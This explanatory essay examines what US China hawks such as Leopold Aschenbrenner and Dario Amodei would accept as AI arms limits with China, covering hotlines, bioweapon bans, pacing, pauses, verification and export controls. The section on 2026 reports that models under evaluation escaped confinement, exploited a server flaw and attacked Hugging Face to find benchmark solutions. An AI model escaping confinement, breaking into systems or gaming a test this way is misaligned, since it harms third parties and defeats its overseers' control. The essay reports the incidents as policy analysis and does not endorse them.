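# When US China hawks say they would accept limits on AI

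## Who are the competition hawks, and what are they being asked to accept?

Competition hawks in the American debate about artificial intelligence (AI) believe the United States must stay ahead of China in the technology, and they judge any limit on it first by its effect on that lead. The lead is the number of months of progress by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of the other's. Many hawks say they would accept an AI arms limit, meaning an agreed restriction between states on building or using advanced AI, under certain conditions, usually that the United States could verify China's restraint, that it kept a secure lead, or both. The value of such an offer depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions and whether the two governments could tell that they had been met.

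### The people and the label

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of a competition hawk. A former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, he released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He expected AI to be able to do most knowledge work as soon as 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to follow and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He therefore concluded that "the United States must win". Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

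Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told CBS News in September that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile piece. He also campaigns for safety rules on his own industry. Anthropic's stated policy is consistent with his position on China. In May 2026 the company wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

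The label "competition hawk" fits Dan Hendrycks badly. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and wrote the national security paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and now leads AI work at Meta. The three want the United States to make its own advanced chips and adopt AI weapons, which sounds hawkish, but they also warn that a bid by any state, including the United States, for dominance through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotage. Hendrycks therefore opposes a US "Manhattan Project" for AI, the crash programme that a commission advising Congress on China recommended in 2024.

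In Congress, the hawks come from both parties. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party when CBS News (2025) interviewed him in October 2025. The White House is harder to classify. David Feith helped make China policy more hawkish during Donald Trump's first term, according to The Wire China, and briefly ran technology policy at the National Security Council in the second. He told the Hudson Institute that the president is now "a lot less hawkish" than much of Washington.

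The administration's handling of export controls supports Feith's view. Most hawks treat these government restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad as the foundation of the American lead. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung, a former intelligence officer, complains that the administration suspended part of its trade blacklist for a year in exchange for China suspending controls on rare earths. He takes this as proof that the White House considers the controls negotiable. Someone who judged every measure by its effect on the AI lead would not have made that trade so readily, if at all.

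### From a hotline to a halt

The proposed limits differ enormously in how much each side would have to give up. The narrowest proposal is an incident hotline, which officials in Washington and Beijing would use to tell each other when an AI system had done something dangerous. The hotline restricts nothing, so strictly speaking it is only a step toward an arms limit.

The next kind of limit is a ban on a single use, such as making biological weapons with AI or giving AI control of nuclear launch. Both countries would keep their models, data centres and place in the race. Shultz reports that Amodei said in the CBS interview that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to produce weapons for bioterrorism.

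Limits on inputs go further because they restrict development itself. Two governments might cap the computing power that a company could use to train a model, or for AI research in general. Such caps are one form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, distinguishes pacing from rules that make companies test a finished model for longer before releasing it. Those rules delay public access to the model, but capabilities keep improving inside the company.

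A more specific proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says nobody has reached it yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to legislate such speed limits. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, he wants the law to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, and Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *A six-week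 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei's wait would be a rule of American law, and would become an arms limit only if China agreed to a matching one.

The broadest limit is a pause, which would halt the development of more capable AI systems. A similar proposal came in late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a moratorium on superintelligence in an open letter that drew more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety.

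Amodei accepts the narrowest of these measures and refuses the broadest in the same essay. In a footnote he applauds the White House for its steps towards an incident hotline with China, while in the main text he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two measures differ in how much the United States would lose if China broke its word. If Beijing concealed an accident, the hotline would have failed, but the United States would be no further behind. If Beijing secretly trained new models during a pause, Chinese labs would close a gap that ChinaTalk puts at only six to seven months. The first reason Amodei gives for refusing a pause is that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He also cites the good that AI could do and his belief that companies can build it safely.

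### Cheating, checking and catching up

Hawks fear that a pause would invite "breakout," in which one party breaks or leaves the agreement and races to a decisive advantage before others can respond. Aschenbrenner thinks breakout would be so easy that no early treaty on superintelligence would survive. Recursive self-improvement adds to the fear because a country whose AI systems did the research could turn a small lead into a large one. If that acceleration were fast enough, Aschenbrenner argues, a lead of only months could decide the contest.

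The usual answer in arms control is verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. Anthropic acknowledged the need for it in June 2026, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. All the leading labs would have to join, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company gave few specifics beyond a loose comparison with agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

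Even a narrow limit on AI may be hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a single class of weapon, yet negotiations on a protocol for checking compliance collapsed in 2001, when, according to the Toda Peace Institute, the United States rejected the draft text. A ban on AI-made bioweapons may likewise be very hard to police. A hawk may still accept one without much confidence in the checking, because it would require little sacrifice and a violation would not by itself end America's lead in AI.

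Export controls slow China without its consent, unlike an arms limit, so a hawk can want both. Amodei, for example, asks Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". Chung estimates that the American stock of advanced AI chips is roughly ten times China's, and he wants the controls to preserve that gap. He also describes how chips get past the controls, through smuggling and through a compliance failure at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that let millions of advanced chips reach the Chinese company Huawei.

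Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower copy part of its ability cheaply. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader, because Chinese labs also benefit from published research, efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, and theft. It estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, about twice the current gap. Nobody can observe that scenario, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a secret Chinese programme would slow somewhat once American labs stopped supplying new models to copy, so China would not race past at full speed during a pause.

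### Why the question became practical in 2026

People have proposed slowing or pausing AI since at least 2023, and for most of that time hawks could answer in general terms. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into another company's systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software vulnerabilities. The models used a previously unknown flaw in server software, reached a machine with internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had concluded it might hold solutions to the benchmark.

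Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less complex incidents, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Amodei called for slower progress for two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he forecast, without offering a calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

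On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao; IFP later counted more than 1,300. The signatories believe their companies may be close to automating AI research, and see a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that work.

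The AI company employees asked for a way to slow AI development and left open when it should be used, but some of the coverage made the request sound bigger. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow development. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder quotes from the personal comments that some of them added, including one by Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. IFP objects that the signatories offered no specific justification for their claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

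For the hawks, the important sentence is the signatories' observation that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. People who build the technology were calling the race an obstacle to slowing down and asking Washington to help remove it. Hawks who had said they would accept limits "only if China does too" now had to explain what would count as China doing so.

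### Five questions for any condition

Conditions for an agreement can be serious terms or polite refusals, and the wording alone rarely shows which. Five questions help tell them apart.

1. Could an outsider see when the condition holds? Even a willing American company makes this difficult. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date and nobody outside will see the work begin. A Chinese lab with something to hide would be harder still to observe.

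2. Is there a threshold? Analysts can measure a lead of twelve months, or at least argue about it with evidence. A "secure" lead can stay out of reach however large the real one grows. IFP wants thresholds for pacing too, and suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still settle in advance what they would do if it crossed a given line.

3. Who decides? It might be the president, Congress, the intelligence agencies or a body that includes Chinese officials. A president who wants a trade deal and a committee chairman who distrusts it may read the same inspection report in opposite ways.

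4. What would the speaker accept in return? Someone might demand full inspection of Chinese data centres and offer only a hotline for it, or might offer a cap on computing power. A condition that comes with no limit attached is simply a demand on China.

5. Does the speaker's own policy bring the condition nearer or push it away? A person who insists on verification can also pay for it. IFP, for instance, recommends a fully verifiable data centre, prize competitions for checking technology and joint preparation with China. It recommends tighter export controls as well, to give the United States more time and leverage. Such controls might make Beijing readier to bargain, or less willing to admit inspectors from a country that is trying to keep chips out of its data centres.

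## What would the author of Situational Awareness accept?

Leopold Aschenbrenner would accept a deal with China, but only once it was clear that the United States would win the race to superintelligence. He explains why he expects any earlier treaty to collapse in the Situational Awareness chapter "The Free World Must Prevail".

### Why he expects an early treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20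 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because the leader would complete decades of weapons research in that time.

He also thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The argument needs this claim because if China's nuclear weapons still deterred the United States, China would find second place uncomfortable but could survive it, and would have less reason to cheat.

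IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives reasons to doubt that ASI could disarm a nuclear state. A state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks to block disabling cyberattacks, and a drone attack on the launchers would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive for retaliation. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but he still considers the outcome clear.

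Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that, with fast recursive self-improvement, a lead of months would be enough to defeat a rival, for instance by hacking its armed forces and shutting them down. A treaty would then protect its members only if they could catch a violator and respond within those months.

Aschenbrenner argues that fear of AI can't be relied on to hold the parties to their word, because it comes with a temptation to cheat. A government that believes AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will also believe it is powerful enough to settle which country dominates the world. The two governments would therefore be ready to sign a serious treaty only when each had the most to gain by breaking it. Even a government that didn't want dominance would have a reason to cheat first if it expected its rival to cheat.

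Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and points to the record of agreements on climate change, which he considers a far easier problem. But he limits this claim to a tight race in the early phase around superintelligence, and he rates the odds of a good enough treaty as slim rather than zero.

### Why he thinks nuclear treaties are different

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner addresses the objection that the United States and the Soviet Union did reach arms control agreements in the 1980s. The two countries cut their arsenals substantially, but each kept thousands of weapons. If one country had started a crash programme to build more, the other could still have destroyed that country in retaliation. Cheating would have gained either side very little, so he calls the arrangement a stable equilibrium.

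He thinks a world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten all the others. Deep disarmament can therefore be more fragile than shallow disarmament. Rapid technological change adds to the danger, since a violator may develop something that nobody else can counter. A ban on superintelligence would have both weaknesses, because nobody would have superintelligence and the first to break the ban might gain an advantage that the others could never reverse.

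The comparison rules out fewer agreements than Aschenbrenner suggests. It counts against those in which a secret violation could give one country a decisive advantage, but it has little bearing on an incident hotline or a ban on letting AI control nuclear launch, neither of which he discusses. Even a limit on development might be fairly stable if it stopped both countries well short of superintelligence, because a country that cheated would need longer to gain a decisive advantage.

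### The deal he would offer

Aschenbrenner's alternative to a treaty starts with a large American lead. He describes a healthy lead as "say 2 years" and says that two months would leave no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it at a critical moment, for example by delaying development for six months or moving a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He accepts this form of pacing without asking China for anything. The United States would impose the limit on itself and could lift it at any time.

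The offer to China comes later, "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". He reasons that Chinese leaders would then know they had lost and would have to negotiate. Washington would also have a reason to make the offer, since a cornered China might otherwise attack Western AI projects in a last attempt to stop them.

He describes his terms most fully in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. It would also guarantee not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs. In return, the other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI systems they deployed, and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses.

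Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead an international regime for superintelligence and to enforce it if necessary. He models it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology to other countries; the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons.

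Aschenbrenner would offer America's democratic allies better terms. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies as partners in building superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Amodei proposed a similar coalition later in 2024 and called it an "entente".

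Under this deal, China would give up building superintelligence, while the United States would keep the system it had built and accept limits only on its use. The deal could prevent a war or a second arms race, but it could not slow the first race because Washington would offer it only when that race was nearly over.

### What he leaves open

Aschenbrenner gives a number, a two-year lead, which is more than many hawks do, but he offers it as an example and never explains how to measure it. The lead could mean the gap between the two countries' best models, the gap in computing power, or the time China would need to catch up if it could no longer copy American work. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the American lead is well under two years on the first and third measures.

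The lead might grow quickly if American companies automated AI research first, but the United States would then gain its safety margin through the same acceleration that the margin was supposed to make safer. The lead could also disappear suddenly. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal their key methods, or the models themselves, and match American capabilities.

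He also doesn't say who would declare the lead sufficient. He expects the government to take control of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging into a national project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. The government would therefore make the decision, but he doesn't say which official or give a test for when victory has become clear.

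Aschenbrenner gives an example that shows how hard the decision would be. Safety measurements look ambiguous, and officials are considering a three-month delay before the next training run. Then they learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. He asks what they should do, but says only that such choices need a serious chain of command. An official could always find a reason to wait for a bigger lead before pausing.

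Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, has since asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better.

The offer works only if Chinese leaders believe they have lost. But Aschenbrenner also wants the research team to work in a secure location under constant monitoring so that its discoveries don't leak. The United States would have to prove how far ahead it was without revealing how it got there, and he does not explain how it could do that.

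Nor does he explain what would happen if China refused. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which is what Aschenbrenner's terms offer. China would also have to trust the United States to keep its word, because if superintelligence were as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, China could do nothing about a breach. He hopes that democratic allies would check American power, but China would not be one of them. His remaining answer is to enforce a ban, which would be extremely dangerous against a country that might still have dozens of usable nuclear warheads.

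### The Future of Life Institute's objection

In September 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply by its director of policy, Brakel (2024). Brakel argues that an arms race makes sense only if someone can win it. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first is in as much danger as everyone else. Brakel quotes Aschenbrenner's admission that reliable control is an unsolved problem and that failure could easily be catastrophic.

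In the table of contents of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls control "a solvable problem" and says that things could go wrong in the rush of an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast recursive self-improvement. On this view, the main danger is haste, and a lead gives researchers more time. This is reasonable if they need an extra six months or a year. If they need ten years, a two-year lead is far too short, and the United States could get the rest of the time only if China slowed down as well. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how hard control is, which nobody knows yet.

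Brakel also warns that China and Russia would probably take military action to stop the United States from gaining permanent dominance. Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger and expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, because rivals would have only a limited time to disable the leading country's computing clusters before that country became too strong to attack. His deal is partly meant to prevent such an attack, but China would have the strongest reason to strike just when an American victory became clear enough for the offer.

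Another question is what China believes. In 2024 Brakel could point to warnings about reckless AI development from Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who leads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Xi Jinping had sent Yao a letter of praise that June. Brakel acknowledged that other prominent figures, including the science minister Yin Hejun, were pushing back against restraint.

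The evidence that China sees the danger is now stronger. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Four days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But the *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as only the journal's view. Meanwhile the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

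This mixture of alarm and ambition is roughly what Aschenbrenner predicted, so Chinese concern does not by itself refute him. The prospects for a treaty depend on how likely each government thinks a disaster would be. A government that saw a one-in-twenty chance of losing control might take the risk to avoid defeat, while one that saw a nine-in-ten chance would have little to gain from breakout. An early treaty could hold if both governments thought the danger was that high and each knew that the other did. The *Qiushi* article gives no odds, and neither government has acted as if it thought disaster that likely.

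Aschenbrenner says that his main claim about a government AI project is a forecast, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that his national security framing makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It is hard to tell how much influence one essay has had, but the point also applies to his offer of a deal after victory. If the Chinese government heard Washington promise such a deal, it would have good reason to race harder.

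### What he has said since

No statement by Aschenbrenner from 2025 or 2026 on the terms of a deal with China is easy to find, though he may have made one. His most prominent recent work is a letter of more than 160 pages to his hedge fund's investors, dated 24 November 2026. He tells them to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*. If he is right, the United States has between one and two years to extend its lead from about six months to the two years he once suggested.

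The letter discusses regulation mostly as a question for investors. According to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*, Aschenbrenner makes his forecast for 2028 "barring a regulatory ban" and says serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade". Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that he expects Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach as much as $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions. Anthropic is one of his fund's largest investments, and he is married to Amodei's chief of staff. He evidently thinks the company could prosper under strict limits, but a revenue forecast does not show whether he would support them or insist that China accept the same.

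## What does Dario Amodei ask for before limits with China?

Before the United States joins China in limiting AI, Dario Amodei asks for a protected American lead and some way to check that China is complying. In 2024 his terms were close to Aschenbrenner's, and China would have received the benefits of AI once it gave up competing. By September 2026 he was proposing a series of agreements, the first of which the two governments could sign while still racing. He is hopeful about a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but he expects a limit on the speed of AI progress to be very difficult and considers a worldwide pause unlikely.

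### The entente of 2024

Amodei first described a bargain with China in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do in medicine and economic development. He saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since autocrats could use it for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would form a coalition.

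In Amodei's plan, the coalition would first gain a clear advantage in AI, even if temporary. It would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use the military superiority it gained from AI as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot, offering the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, as Aschenbrenner had four months earlier.

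China would face the choice last. As other countries joined the coalition, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the bargain too. They would stop competing with the democracies to get the benefits of AI and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

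Amodei's terms were for a rival that had already lost, and they put no limit on the coalition's own AI. He did not say how large the coalition's advantage had to be. The coalition would know it was far enough ahead only when China accepted the terms, so until then it would have a reason to push further.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the strategy the same month in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. Tegmark argued that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so winning would not make the coalition safe. Brakel had made a similar argument to Aschenbrenner. Tegmark called the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race because the winner would not end up better off than the loser.

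Under Tegmark's alternative, the United States and China would each set binding safety standards for their own companies to protect themselves from a disaster at home, so the two governments would not need to trust each other. They could still compete in "tool AI", systems that people build for particular purposes and can keep under control. Once both countries had standards, both would want the rest of the world to adopt them. The plan works if both governments fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. A government that feared defeat more would loosen its standards as soon as it suspected its rival of doing so.

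Amodei rejects Tegmark's premise. In Part 2 of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that he believes companies can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Part 2, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if it stopped being true. However, TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei in September 2026 admitting that researchers "still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

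### Chips before talks

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to make. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei disagreed with some commentators' conclusion that export controls had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

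If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI systems, and Amodei feared that China would devote more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have these systems, at least for a time. That lead might become lasting, because AI systems could help build better ones. He thought the outcome depended most on well-enforced export controls. In a footnote, he said he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

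He gave a calmer view of DeepSeek itself in an interview soon afterwards, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He said that the company had made some real innovations, but that its low costs fitted an existing trend in which the price of a given level of ability fell roughly fourfold a year. He was concerned that a Chinese company might now have joined the handful of American companies able to train the most advanced models. If Chinese engineers were that good, the American lead would depend more on chips.

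A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, or to enforce an agreement if they accepted one.

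He did see room for a slight slowdown. Democracies could deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully, while still finishing comfortably ahead. This is very close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using up part of the lead, and it likewise requires nothing of China.

Amodei made one exception to his scepticism about treaties. He thought governments might agree to restrain AI's use in biological weapons, because they had signed treaties against such weapons before and even dictators do not want a massive bioterrorist attack. Eight months later he made such a restraint the first level of his plan for agreements with China.

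### A coalition with an entry test

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed the entente again without using the name. Amodei wanted democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another, coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and spread the economic benefits of AI. He again wanted to make joining steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so.

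He also argued that a lead would matter a great deal, because a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If the Chinese government believed that, it would fear an American lead as much as he feared a Chinese one.

A non-democratic country could join if it met the coalition's standards, which were more specific than the 2024 terms. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposed for the United States. Those safeguards include banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic law enforcement and giving anyone facing legal action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

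Outsiders could check much of this by reading a country's laws and watching its courts. But the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of the ways it keeps power, so for Beijing this was a demand for political change. Amodei accepted that some states might never join, in which case the coalition would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that stayed committed to repression. He did not propose any limits that both China and the coalition would observe.

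The Toda Peace Institute objected that coordination among democracies is only a beginning, because the dangers of AI affect everyone. It wants a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition to work with the United Nations, certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It also wants verification that works between rivals who do not trust each other. Amodei moved partway towards this in September, when he included China in his plan.

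### Why he changed his mind about slowing down

Between the June and September essays, Anthropic endorsed the open letter about pacing that Amodei had signed. In its statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for tools to deliberately slow AI development.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for his position. He wrote that recursive self-improvement had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what badly aligned agents would already do.

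He also explained why he saw little point in slowing down when people first proposed it in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He now believed that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

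According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that AI companies in democracies could slow down on their own only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed further. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the essay, concludes that he treats protecting the lead as a condition for slowing down.

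To protect it, Amodei wants bans on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Qubit reports that Anthropic had just accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using 151 million interactions with Claude to try to copy its abilities. Amodei also wants labs to guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, according to World Journal's Chinese-language account, *美大佬喊「AI煞車」 環時：新冷戰劇本 為遏制中國發展*.

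The rule about the lead is hard to reconcile with the year or two Amodei says researchers need, because ChinaTalk puts the lead at only six to seven months. The remaining time would have to come from a longer lead or from China agreeing to slow down too.

The limit Amodei later asked Congress to pass, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, is small enough to fit within the present lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026). He estimated that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

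If Chinese labs did not slow down at all, the longer delay would leave the United States one to three and a half months ahead. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, Washington could impose the waiting period without a deal with Beijing, but the wait would use up much of the lead Amodei wants to protect.

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, objects that Amodei never says what the lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories or better cyber defences. Amodei warns, for example, that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones, but Bauschard points out that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. He would ask what one side could do to the other, how reliably, and for how long. Answering those questions would be harder than comparing test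 scores, but an official would learn more from the answers about how much the United States could safely slow down.

### Four levels of agreement

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators work inside each AI company. Second, companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate, "to the extent this is possible". *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), in The Korea Times, quotes Amodei as saying that pacing the whole world "will require cooperation with China".

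Aditya Sinha, a policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, describes the third step as four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the lowest to a full pause at the highest.

**A ban on bioweapons.** Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi could agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons when they met in late September, according to *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post. He treats this as the easiest of the four agreements to reach. Accounts of his proposal don't include a particular inspection scheme. The blogger asks how the United States would detect a violation before China used the weapon, since researchers can work on isolated computers without producing signals like those of a nuclear test.

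That objection is strong when the concern is a secret state weapons programme, but weaker if the two governments mainly want to stop terrorists from getting help from AI. They could then require companies to make their models refuse to give that help, and anyone could test a released model by asking for it. The ChinaTalk interview in 2025 had already covered DeepSeek's models generating information about bioweapons. The test would still miss a model that someone had altered after downloading it, which is a serious gap because several leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download.

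**A standards body.** The second level is probably a global standards body, though TechRadar, which reports the proposal, does not say which of the four levels it is. It would presumably set common rules for testing and safeguards. Amodei admits that giving such a body "real teeth" would be hard. Sinha says Amodei also suggests sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing, which would require much less trust because neither country would have to stop doing anything.

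The third level, a speed limit, would restrict how fast AI systems could improve their successors. Amodei models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated caps on nuclear missiles. *Silly* quotes him calling a speed limit a longer-term goal and "very difficult", because each country has a military incentive to keep improving its AI.

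Sinha thinks the comparison with SALT fails on verification. Satellites can count missiles, but an observer outside a data centre can't see whether the AI inside is training its successor or answering users' questions. The two governments could instead limit inputs such as computing power, but Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around such limits.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as the way to check compliance. He calls this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compares it to having bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. According to Qubit, Anthropic promised the evaluators office passes, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk analysts. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company could black out passages sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons.

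People with that access could check a waiting period fairly well, because they could see whether researchers were already using the new model. Applying the same method to China would be much harder. Each country's labs would have to admit evaluators whom the other government trusted. Mowshowitz reports that American companies are already withholding part of the promised access from friendly evaluators to protect their intellectual property. They would surely be more guarded with anyone who might report to the Chinese government. Embedded evaluators also couldn't check a secret project, because nobody would know where to send them.

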